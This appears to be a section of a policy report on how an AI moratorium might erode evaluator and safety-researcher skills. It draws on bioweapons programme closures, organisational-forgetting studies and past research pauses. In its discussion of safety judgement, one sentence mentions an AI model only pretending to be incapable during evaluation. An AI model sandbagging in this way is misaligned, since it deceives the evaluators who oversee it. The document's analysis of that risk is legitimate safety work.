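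A pausing country's AI evaluators might also have less access to the systems they were supposed to judge. German regulators discuss reactor safety with their neighbours through treaties and European bodies, and German researchers learn about new designs by joining international projects. German firms that supply parts to foreign reactors also bring back knowledge. AI evaluators could download and test foreign models with public weights, an option German inspectors don't have with French reactors. But they would have no right to examine a foreign company's closed models or observe their training unless their government had negotiated that right.

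A closed AI laboratory would leave much less work behind than a closed nuclear plant. A company can delete a model in minutes, whereas Germany has to pay people for more than twenty years to dismantle its reactors. That obligation gave German plant workers secure jobs, funded by money already set aside. Someone would still have to monitor the AI models that remained in use, but unlike German operators, who had to save for dismantling, AI companies do not have to set aside money for this work.

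AI safety staff would have one clear advantage over German nuclear engineers, because the systems they practice on would survive. After Germany shut down its last three reactors, nobody could learn from running them. An AI company could preserve a model's weights, and a student in 2040 could test the same model that evaluators tested in 2026, on far cheaper chips. The student would still need an experienced evaluator to explain the results, and a government that wanted experienced evaluators in 2040 would have to keep hiring them throughout the moratorium.

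## Where biological weapons specialists went when programmes closed

Germany's ministries feared losing their nuclear experts. A government that closes a biological weapons programme has the same fear, because the people who know how to turn a disease into a weapon are among the few who can recognise such a weapon and protect others from it. It also has to worry that they will work for someone else. An AI moratorium could cause both problems, since dismissed engineers might take dangerous skills to secret projects and dismissed evaluators might leave protective work for jobs such as web development.

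The American government chose to close its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet programme lost its funding in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Fort Detrick after 1969

The US Army designed its germ weapons at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defensive measures, according to the news site LAist. Research on protecting people from disease could therefore continue at the base, which became home to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID).

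In October 1971 Nixon announced that Fort Detrick would become a centre for cancer research. DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years* reports that a private contractor opened the centre in June 1972 with 21 employees, and that three months later it had 193. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) wanted the army's scientific library and promised to keep it open to everyone. According to NCI at Frederick's *Echoes from the Past*, other federal agencies were meanwhile setting up biodefence groups elsewhere on the base. The army's biological warfare facilities at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a national centre for toxicology, as Nixon's White House had announced in January 1971.

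New owners took over the buildings and books within a few years. It is much less clear how many of the weapons staff moved to the cancer centre, stayed for defensive work or left. The cancer centre can't have employed many former weapons staff at first, since it opened more than two years after Nixon ended the programme and began with so few people. A technician who lost a job in 1970 would have had to find other work until it opened.

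Bill Patrick was one senior expert who stayed. He had done biological research at Fort Detrick for two decades, received five patents and run its product development division. According to *Germs*, a book about biological weapons, he moved to defensive work there when the weapons programme ended. In 1985 the FBI sent for him to investigate a salmonella outbreak in Oregon. At the compound of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult, he noticed a germ incubator, which was odd equipment for a health clinic, and sensed that the cult had caused the outbreak.

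Sixteen years after the closure, the government could still call on Patrick, who had practical experience of germ weapons. Keeping a few people like him in related work costs little. But he would eventually retire, and a scientist who joined Fort Detrick in 1975 could not have gained the same experience.

### Nobody left to judge a threat

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks this loss has harmed the United States. She and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that the country no longer has anyone with the authority to say whether a supposed biological weapon is feasible. It still has nuclear weapons experts who can correct a wild claim about a bomb. American officials have been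 saying since the 1980s that biological weapons are easy to make, and she has found it very hard to change their minds.

Even veterans can at first underestimate how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, an interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course it was easy. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he thought at each stage of something else the terrorists would have to know or another specialist they would need, and he ended by admitting that it was "not that simple". Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Someone who had only read the files could hardly have corrected themselves like this.

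The mistake may have been expensive. The historian Alex Spelling, reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), writes that the United States has spent tens of billions of dollars on protection against biological terrorism. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks much of the money was wasted, because natural outbreaks are more likely. A lack of experts can't explain all of this spending, though, because politicians would have wanted to act after the anthrax letters whatever the experts told them.

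Inspectors thirty years into an AI moratorium could be in the same position. If none of them had ever trained a large model, they might panic over an impossible story about a secret project or ignore a true one.

There is little sign that closing the American programme spread dangerous skills to other countries. The main harm was a partial loss of protective skill. Defensive researchers kept studying diseases and ways to counter them, but the country gradually lost the people who knew from experience what it takes to make a weapon.

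### The collapse of Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug company. Several ministries and the Academy of Sciences ran other parts of the programme.

Estimates of the workforce depend heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) gives his total of about 70,000 people, including some 40,000 at Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), puts the total at about 65,000 and estimates that roughly 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons. Many Biopreparat sites also made ordinary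 medicines, which may explain why this figure is lower than Alibek's 40,000. The two totals are close, but Smithson also drew on Alibek, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered its closure. The government cut the institutes' budgets, and thousands of scientists and technicians stopped receiving their pay. The table shows where people went, according to *Bioweapons from Russia*.

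| What happened | Estimate | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Left Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia | 3,500 people, late 1980s to 1994 | Doesn't show where they went |
| Left the microbiology centre at Obolensk | 54% of all staff and 28% of scientists with doctorates, 1990 to 1996 | Doesn't show where they went |
| Emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere | About 300 former Biopreparat scientists | One Pentagon official's estimate |
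| Went to work in Iran | At least five | Colleagues' recollections, told to a newspaper |
| Received international grants for civilian research | 1,055 biologists by early 1999 | Not all need have come from Biopreparat |

Some directors tried to keep their best scientists by dismissing junior colleagues and technicians, which may be why Obolensk lost a smaller share of its scientists with doctorates. This probably preserved less skill than it seemed to, because technicians also knew a lot about the germs and the weapons.

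Most people who left seem to have gone into ordinary jobs. By 1999 Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times, according to *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008). *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The 300 known emigrants would be about 3 per cent of Biopreparat's scientists and engineers.

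Far more skill therefore went out of use than went abroad. Closing the programme was meant to cause some of that loss. But the same people knew how to diagnose and treat dangerous diseases, and a virologist who sold clothes at a market in Novosibirsk could no longer help in an epidemic.

### Why so few went to hostile governments

Most of the former weapons scientists Iran approached refused to go, although it promised some of them as much as $5,000 a month. That was about fifty times the average salary of a senior Russian scientist, and those salaries often went unpaid. Issues in Science and Technology suggested that few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends to live in a foreign culture, even for far more money. This offers some reassurance to governments that fear an exodus of AI researchers, although moving from San Francisco to London is much easier than moving from Siberia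 to Tehran.

The same thing happened with Soviet nuclear scientists. Many moved to the West, but the mass exodus to hostile states never came, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all working on nuclear weapons. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) argued that countries almost never recruit foreigners for such programmes and instead send their own scientists abroad to train, then bring them home. While Western governments were paying Russian experts not to leave, Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its nuclear reactors.

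Parrish and Robinson (2000) called this "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. During an AI moratorium, governments could likewise closely watch their own experts but overlook the foreign students learning from them.

Russian scientists could also help a foreign government without leaving home, by advising it by email or selling it documents. Nobody has a good count of such cases. The low number of emigrants is good news, but a few people helping from home might still do serious harm. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that one or two people like the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs could cause damage.

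### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research

Western governments responded with grants. The largest programme was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in 1992. It began operating in 1994, according to Gerber and Ball. Scher and colleagues cite the centre in their draft AI treaty.

Teams of scientists competed for grants by proposing civilian projects, preferably ones with commercial prospects. At least some members of each team had to be weapons researchers. Scientists on funded projects received about $400 to $700 a month, which was far less than Iran's best offers but several times a normal salary, and they could stay in their own country. The center also paid for travel, training and help with patents.

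The center concentrated on nuclear and missile experts at first. It began to include biologists in 1994, but cautiously, because research on a dangerous disease can also help someone make a weapon. Former biological weapons specialists took part in only 4 per cent of its projects in 1996 and about 15 per cent in 1998. Even if all 1,055 biologists in the table had worked for Biopreparat, they would have been only about 12 per cent of its scientists and engineers.

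By December 2007 the center had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a total cost of $785.2 million, or about $11,300 per participant. If all of that had gone on pay, at $400 to $700 a month, it would have covered 16 to 28 months for each person. The money also had to cover other costs, so many participants must have depended on other work for most of those years.

The center still cost far less than the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which would have spent the same $785 million in about two months. Even allowing for the cost of maintaining warheads, the difference gives some idea of how much less it costs to keep scientists in civilian research than to keep them practising on weapons.

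Like any grant programme, the center depended on political support. Nearly twenty years after the center was founded, Russia was preparing to withdraw from it. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* describes the decision as a sign that Russian scientists had lost political influence.

### Whether the grants made a difference

The best evidence comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, which *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) used to assess Western aid. Interviewers visited twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. Their questions included whether the scientists would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Few people refused to take part, and the interviewers' employer later called back 15 per cent of participants to check that the interviews had happened.

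About a fifth of the Russian scientists said they would consider working for a rogue state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, reports that 12 per cent of those who had received a Western grant would consider it, compared with 25 per cent of those who had applied without success or never applied. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

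That may be too confident, because the grants weren't given out at random. Scientists had to apply, and the best proposals won. A chemist who already enjoyed working with Americans was presumably more likely to apply and less likely to want a job in North Korea, with or without a grant. Researchers can adjust for age or field, but not easily for an attitude that nobody measured before the grants began.

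Comparing the winners with people who applied and lost would help, since both groups wanted Western money. But only 12 per cent of the sample, about 72 people, had applied unsuccessfully. If a quarter of them would have considered working for a hostile state, that is 18 people, and a few different answers would noticeably change the result.

Ball and Gerber had one good piece of evidence that the money mattered. In a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they reported that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work for such countries. If successful scientists were simply more content to stay, winners of Russian grants should have been more content too. But Russian grants tended to be small, and they may have appealed to scientists who were already less interested in the West.

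The answers may also be unreliable. The interviewers promised confidentiality, but they told people the survey would help evaluate Western aid, and the US State Department was paying for it. A scientist living on an American grant had a reason not to admit an interest in North Korea.

The survey also missed many of the people who mattered most. It covered only "open" institutes, which did some military research but had never been part of the closed weapons complex. Scientists there who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing to leave than their colleagues, so the results may apply more widely. In 2004 the researchers surveyed 600 people at eleven closed biological institutes, but the institutes insisted that their own employees ask the questions, so Gerber and Ball left the answers out of their 2008 analysis. At the open institutes, the survey missed some people who had already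 left, because interviewers had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or somewhere distant and another 83 who no longer worked there.

Saying you would consider a job is also very different from taking it. If a fifth of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had felt the same way, there would have been 1,800 potential recruits, but the reports from Iran named only a few. The grants probably persuaded some scientists to stay, but it is impossible to say how much of the 13-point difference they caused. A government that offered similar grants to AI researchers could measure their effect by choosing at random among equally good applicants.

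### Why a few recruits could not rebuild a weapons programme

Scientists who did go abroad took less expertise with them than governments feared. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that intangible factors such as skill and organisation limit what weapons programmes can achieve. Much of the skill is tacit, as in nuclear weapons design. Bioweapons work is also difficult because living organisms behave unpredictably and experience with one disease is of little help with another.

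When the Vector institute opened in the 1970s, many of its staff were leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an existing weapons institute. American scientists, who had begun without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

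Much of what the specialists learned belonged to the team. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* quotes a passage from the book in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge, "shared by all team members but possessed entirely by none". A weapons programme needs people to study the organism, produce it in quantity and test it, and engineers to design the weapon, and these groups must keep consulting one another. A government that recruited five microbiologists from Obolensk could have studied the organism, but would still have needed people to produce it, test it and design the weapon.

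Soviet secrecy left each specialist with an even smaller fragment of the knowledge. Smithson describes four levels of access. Newcomers might think they were doing ordinary research on bacteria, and they were forbidden to talk to scientists in the neighbouring laboratory. They did not learn that they were working on offensive weapons until they reached the third level. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute, let alone in the whole programme. This secrecy made the programme less efficient, but it also meant that most emigrants could not have described the complete process even if they had wanted to.

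Skills can also depend on a particular place. A young Belgian researcher spent a year at a laboratory in New York learning to prepare a cell extract for growing a virus. He had mastered it by the end of the year but couldn't repeat it back in Belgium, perhaps because the water was different.

But one visitor can be very useful to a team that already has nearly everything it needs. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of making up the numbers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists came to Britain and demonstrated the trick of greasing a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The British team could match the results after about a year of practice. A country with good universities and an established weapons programme could benefit from a few Russian recruits in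 the same way. In 1995 the Sunday Times reported that Russian experts had helped Iran make a "quantum leap" in biological weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings are a reason to doubt a leap that large.

Her reviewers questioned how far the argument goes. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, pointed out that the book never defines success. A crude weapon for killing civilians may require much less skill than one an army can use reliably on a battlefield. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk, and Hymans noted that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Soviet scientists were still struggling to make a satisfactory weapon years later. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought the book did not distinguish enough between creating knowledge and keeping it, which may require different conditions.

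Technology can also make tacit skill unnecessary. When scientists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that laboratories now buy a machine for it. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* also doubts that the obstacles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes will survive further progress in biotechnology.

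Communal knowledge would probably give less protection in AI. Training a frontier model takes a large team whose members each know only part of the work, so five engineers who joined a secret project would also be missing most of their colleagues. But they could bring the code with them, and unlike a biological production process, it would not fail because the local water was different. They could also use AI agents to do some of their missing colleagues' work.

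### When grants keep a weapons team together

If weapons skill belongs to teams, paying a team to stay together preserves it. Western governments often funded scientists to keep studying the same diseases at their old institutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this was fine where people had mostly worked alone, but dangerous where the important skill was shared across a team, because the grants kept whole teams together and their skills fresh. Such a team could have moved abroad together, or gone back to making weapons if Russia had restarted its programme. She supported the policy in the early 2000s but changed her mind after studying how particular institutes worked.

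Some conservative members of Congress had raised a similar objection in the 1990s. Anne Harrington, who coordinated scientific cooperation at the State Department, replied that Russia would study dangerous diseases anyway, so it was better to know the scientists and steer them toward peaceful work. Joint projects let Americans into laboratories that had once been top secret. The United States was also spending $1.5 million on better security and record-keeping for Vector's more than 15,000 virus strains, which included smallpox and Ebola. Splitting up the teams would have reduced one danger but could have left fewer competent people to guard the collection.

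A government that pays a frontier AI company's former staff to do safety research would face the same choice. If it expects to lift the moratorium in two years, it should want them to stay together, because they will be better at the research and ready to resume development safely. If it intends the ban to be permanent, it may prefer to give each of them a job at a different university. Separating them would make it harder for them to build a forbidden model, but would probably also make their safety research worse.

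## How fast skills fade when production stops

The weapons laboratories and biological institutes lost skills, but there are no good measurements of how fast. Factories have better figures because their managers record how many hours of labour go into each ship or aircraft. If the hours rise after production slows or stops, the workforce may have lost some of its skill. Economists call this loss organisational forgetting.

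### A formula for forgetting

Economists usually describe it with a short formula:

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the organisation's experience at the start of month t, counted in finished units such as ships, and q(t−1) is the number of units it finished in the previous month. The retention rate, λ, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next without new practice. If a shipyard with an experience of 100 ships stops work and λ is 0.95, it has 95 ships' worth of experience left after one month, about 90 after two, and about 54 (100 × 0.95¹²) after a year.

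On a typical learning curve, the labour needed for each ship falls by a fixed percentage every time experience doubles. If that percentage is 20, a drop in the yard's experience from 100 ships' worth to 54 raises the labour per ship by about 22 per cent. With a monthly retention rate of 0.75, the yard would have only about 3 ships' worth of experience left after a year, and each ship would take about three times as much labour. A small difference in the monthly rate therefore matters a great deal in a long halt.

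The formula also covers slowdowns. At a retention rate of 0.95, a yard that builds ten ships a month eventually levels off at an experience of 200, where it loses ten ships' worth of experience a month, as much as it gains. If it permanently cuts production to five ships a month, its experience falls towards 100. A complete halt would take it to 100 in less than 14 months, whereas at half speed it would still have about 154 after a year. If the yard stopped for a year and then went back to ten ships a month, it would regain less than half of the lost experience in the following year.

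Individuals seem to forget in roughly the same way. In the experiment described in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then did it again up to 114 days later. They forgot more if they had learned more or been away longer, but how fast they had learned made no difference. The amount learned and the time away explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the 31 people who produced usable results.

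### Liberty ships

Researchers estimate the retention rate, λ, indirectly from a factory's records of output and labour. They try different values of λ and keep the one that best predicts the hours of labour. Suppose two yards have each built 100 ships, one mostly in the past few months and the other mostly a year ago. If the yard with the older experience needs more hours for its next ship, the best value of λ will be below 1. But that yard might be slower for another reason, such as a steel shortage, which researchers will mistake for forgetting unless they have data on it.

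The best-known estimates concern Liberty ships, cargo ships that the United States built in large numbers to a standard design during the Second World War. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the shipyards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month, according to a passage from César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have kept 3 to 14 per cent of its knowledge after a year. If AI safety teams forgot that fast, even a six-month pause would be very damaging.

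Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than this estimate and "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave a yard with 48 to 69 per cent of its experience after a year.

Thompson could use the archive records to allow for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard that has built 50 cargo ships switches to a version that takes 20 per cent more labour, someone who only counts ships will see the hours per ship rise and conclude that the workers have lost skill. AI companies could easily make the same mistake after a pause. If a safety team took longer to evaluate the first new model than the last old one, the team might have lost some skill, or the new model might be harder to evaluate.

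### Lockheed's L-1011

Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-body airliner, sold less well than the company had hoped. Output fell sharply in the mid-1970s and later recovered, and some later aircraft took more labour to build than earlier ones. An ordinary learning curve can't explain that, because on such a curve the labour needed per aircraft only falls. In a study published in 2000, the economist C. Lanier Benkard attributed the increase to forgetting, and estimated that Lockheed retained about 61 per cent of its experience from one year to the next. That is a loss of about 4 per cent a month, close to the lower estimates for the Liberty ships.

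Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski challenged this explanation in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew what happened on its assembly line when production slowed or sped up. Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they thought other researchers had left out important causes of delay. Strikes and parts shortages raise costs, and so does a grounded aircraft, because an airline may demand that the manufacturer take a spare part out of an unfinished plane.

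Costs at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. A model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft closely matched the actual costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, even when output was rising and costs were unusually high. The researchers had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, but forgetting again played a much smaller role than in earlier research.

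The argument is convincing about ordinary ups and downs in production but less so about a long halt. During the strikes, supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the line, so some people kept practising throughout. Strikes are also much shorter than most proposed AI restrictions. The evidence suggests that an organisation can recover quickly from a short stoppage if its senior staff keep working. That would be encouraging for a company that paused for a few months and kept its safety team at work.

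### Forgetting and losing people

A shipyard can lose skill because its workers get out of practice or because they leave. Production records for ships and aircraft don't track individual workers, so they can't be used to separate the two causes. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates them using records that track individual paramedics on ambulance crews in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. It measures how long a crew took to get an injured patient to hospital after the call, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest ambulance, so experienced paramedics didn't get easier cases.

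An ambulance company kept about 70 per cent of its experience from one quarter to the next, or about a quarter of it over a year. Individual records showed that the company kept about 77 per cent of the experience of people who stayed, but only 37 per cent of the experience of those who had left. David and Brachet calculated that, when a novice replaced an average paramedic, turnover accounted for about 62 per cent of the forgetting, and the fading of individual skill accounted for the other 38 per cent.

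Turnover rates alone didn't reveal this loss. If one company replaces a veteran and another replaces someone hired last month, both report one departure, but the first has lost far more experience.

The rates had a small effect on patients, although they sound alarming. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury case added about one second to the next trip, so a month away would add about half a minute to a 36-minute trip. Speed can matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but few people would consider a paramedic incompetent for being half a minute slower.

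We also can't assume that the 62 per cent figure applies to an AI pause. Most of the paramedics kept working, so their skills had little time to fade between cases. If a restriction stopped everyone at a company from training models, fading skill might account for a much larger share of the loss.

These estimates are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of work and use different methods. Here they are converted to the same scale.

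| Work | Researchers | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year without new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships | Thompson | 3–6% according to Hidalgo, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all |
| L-1011 airliners | Benkard | About 4% | About 61% |
| Ambulance trips | David and Brachet | About 11% | About 24% |

Estimates of skill loss vary too widely to choose a rate for AI safety work. The two sets of figures for the Liberty ships differ so much that a planner should distrust any single estimate, including a reassuring one.

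### Britain's Astute submarines

None of these estimates comes from an organisation that stopped for years and then had to resume difficult work. Britain nearly did this with its nuclear-powered submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness finished the last of its four Vanguard submarines, which carry the country's nuclear missiles, in 1999. They had been designed much earlier, and little new design work followed for years. The shipyard also cut thousands of jobs after the Cold War. The government ordered the first three submarines of the next class, the Astute, in 1997, and construction began in 2001.

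By late 2009 the programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. The Royal Navy commissioned the first boat in August 2010, about five years later than originally planned. The builders needed help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building submarines while Britain had not.

*Learning from Experience*, a 2011 study of the programme by the American research organisation RAND, attributed much of the trouble to the long gap, during which experienced designers and managers had left. The defence ministry had added to the trouble by handing much of its responsibility to the main contractor and cutting its own technical staff, which left it with fewer people who could spot a problem. The contractor had little experience of designing submarines, and the designers were also learning to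 use new three-dimensional design software. The loss of skills during the gap therefore explains only part of the £1.35 billion.

The shipyard had never closed, and it was still finishing the last Vanguard when the Astute order arrived. Welders and fitters therefore had recent practice, while designers had gone much longer without a new submarine to design. An AI pause could similarly leave evaluators with more recent practice than people who design training methods.

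Britain could also ask an ally's submarine builder, Electric Boat, for help. If only one country paused AI development, its companies might later hire alignment researchers from countries that had carried on. After a worldwide moratorium, companies would have no such source of help, because all of them would have stopped.

### The Saturn V's engines

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The F-1 last flew in 1973. About forty years later, while NASA was considering more powerful boosters for a new rocket, a team of mostly young engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart an F-1 that had been in storage.

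NASA still had a great deal of documentation, despite a popular story that it had lost the blueprints. But the original builders had assembled the engines largely by hand and hadn't written down all the small adjustments they made to each one. The young engineers scanned the parts to make accurate computer models, repaired some of the parts, and in January 2013 fired the engine's gas generator, which drives its fuel pumps.

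The engineers had never worked on the F-1, but they were able to understand it from the documents and a surviving engine, and they got an important part of it, the gas generator, working again. They did not rebuild the whole engine, so there is no reliable figure for how long that would take or what it would cost. Manufacturing dozens of engines that are safe enough to carry people is also much harder than firing a gas generator.

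Contractors who proposed a new version of the F-1 rocket engine planned to simplify it and use modern manufacturing methods, which would have made some of the old craftsmanship unnecessary. Engineers restarting AI development after a long moratorium might likewise find better ways of training models than their predecessors had used, but checking that the result was safe would be harder for them than for rocket engineers.

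### Losing experts to retirement

Astute and the F-1 lost people for several reasons, including layoffs and cancelled programmes. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government-owned company that runs dams and power stations, the problem was simply retirement. Around 2000, many experienced staff were close to leaving, and some knew things about their equipment that nobody else did.

The company rated each employee from 1 to 5 on how soon they were likely to retire and from 1 to 5 on how hard it would be to replace what they knew, then multiplied the two scores. Someone who was about to retire and had unique knowledge of an essential system scored 25, while someone equally close to retirement in a job that was easy to fill scored 5. Managers could therefore concentrate on a few people instead of interviewing everyone before they left.

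For each person with a high score, managers asked what knowledge the company would lose, what would happen without it, and what to do about it. Sometimes the answer was to write instructions or have a younger colleague work alongside the expert. Sometimes it was better to replace the equipment so that nobody would need the knowledge, and some knowledge was not worth keeping.

The International Atomic Energy Agency later recommended the method to other nuclear organisations, which suggests that experts found it sensible. It is much harder to tell how well it worked. If a power station ran smoothly after an expert retired, the successor may have learned enough, or the knowledge may never have been needed. The method also depends on knowing in advance roughly when someone will leave. Managers can estimate when an expert will retire, but they can't predict when an alignment researcher will accept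 an offer from a rival. The method would therefore be only moderately useful during a restriction lasting a year or two, but more useful under a treaty lasting decades, when retirement would matter as much as it did with Fogbank.

### Which of these skills resemble AI safety work

Some safety work resembles building ships or driving ambulances in that it involves fixed steps that people do faster with practice. Examples include running a standard set of evaluations, setting up a large training run and following a procedure for a security incident. Earlier research cited by David and Brachet suggests that such steps are especially easy to forget, and that people lose speed more readily than accuracy. A safety team that returned to this work after a year might be slower at first but no less careful. The delay would cost money but would not necessarily be dangerous, as long as the company gave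 the team more time.

The judgement that safety work depends on is harder to compare. An evaluator deciding whether a model is really incapable or only pretending has no fixed sequence to follow, and doing it faster does not necessarily mean doing it better. The closest comparison is probably with other professionals. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analysed seven years of projects at a firm of architects and engineers and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". It also found that the firm learned faster as it gained experience.

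This is encouraging, but it comes from a single firm that was working on projects throughout the seven years. It is therefore better evidence about a slowdown, in which safety researchers would still have new models to work on, than about a long halt.

Keeping people busy with related work may not preserve their skills either. Paramedics also treat strokes and heart attacks, but David and Brachet found little sign that this experience made them quicker with injured patients. If the same is true of AI, alignment researchers could get out of practice even while doing other technical work.

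AI changes so quickly that new models can make a safety researcher's experience irrelevant, a problem the shipyards hardly had. Researchers can also forget what they know. Both effects would lower the retention rate in the formula. As an illustration, if people who stop practising forget 5 per cent of what they know each month and new models make another 5 per cent useless, only about 29 per cent of their original experience would still be useful after a year.

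A worldwide pause would remove the second kind of loss while it lasted, so people who stopped practising would keep about 54 per cent. People who kept testing existing models would also avoid most of the forgetting, because their work (q in the formula) would not fall to zero.

David and Brachet point out that an experienced worker's departure also matters less when new technology would soon have made that experience worthless. An expert in aligning chatbots who left the field in 2023 took away some knowledge that newer agents have since made obsolete. But other skills, such as recognising a misleading result, probably last much longer than knowledge of any particular model. No one has measured how much of a safety researcher's skill lasts in this way, so a retention rate taken from a shipyard could easily be too high or too low.

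## What temporary bans on biological research did to researchers

Biologists have several times halted only a few kinds of experiment, while their laboratories stayed open and their colleagues kept working. Most proposed AI pauses would similarly stop capability research at companies that kept serving customers. This makes them more like the biology pauses than like a shipyard running out of orders, when nearly everyone there stops building ships.

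### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry. The other gave them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The committee advised caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it, and other research in molecular biology continued as before.

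The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary guidelines. Researchers could resume most of the experiments with precautions that matched the likely danger, but the riskiest stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976. These lasted far longer than the halt. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) did not propose a replacement until August 2026.

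There is little sign that the halt drove people away. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980 for research on recombinant DNA. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer first moved genes between living organisms, and companies have since used their methods to develop thousands of products, including human growth hormone and a hepatitis B vaccine. But the technique was new and extremely useful, so the field would probably have grown with or without a halt. We also can't tell from prizes and products whether any students switched to other subjects in 1974.

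The researchers had two advantages that AI staff might not have. They had chosen the terms themselves, and they knew when the ban would be reviewed, because the committee had called for a meeting in early 1975 to decide what to do next.

### The funding pause of 2014

The next halts concerned influenza. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says the teams wanted to learn which genetic changes to watch for in wild viruses. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

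On 17 October 2014 the White House imposed a broader pause, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu samples. It stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Researchers working under government contracts had to stop, while HHS, the health department, asked those with grants to pause voluntarily. The announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure what to do, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

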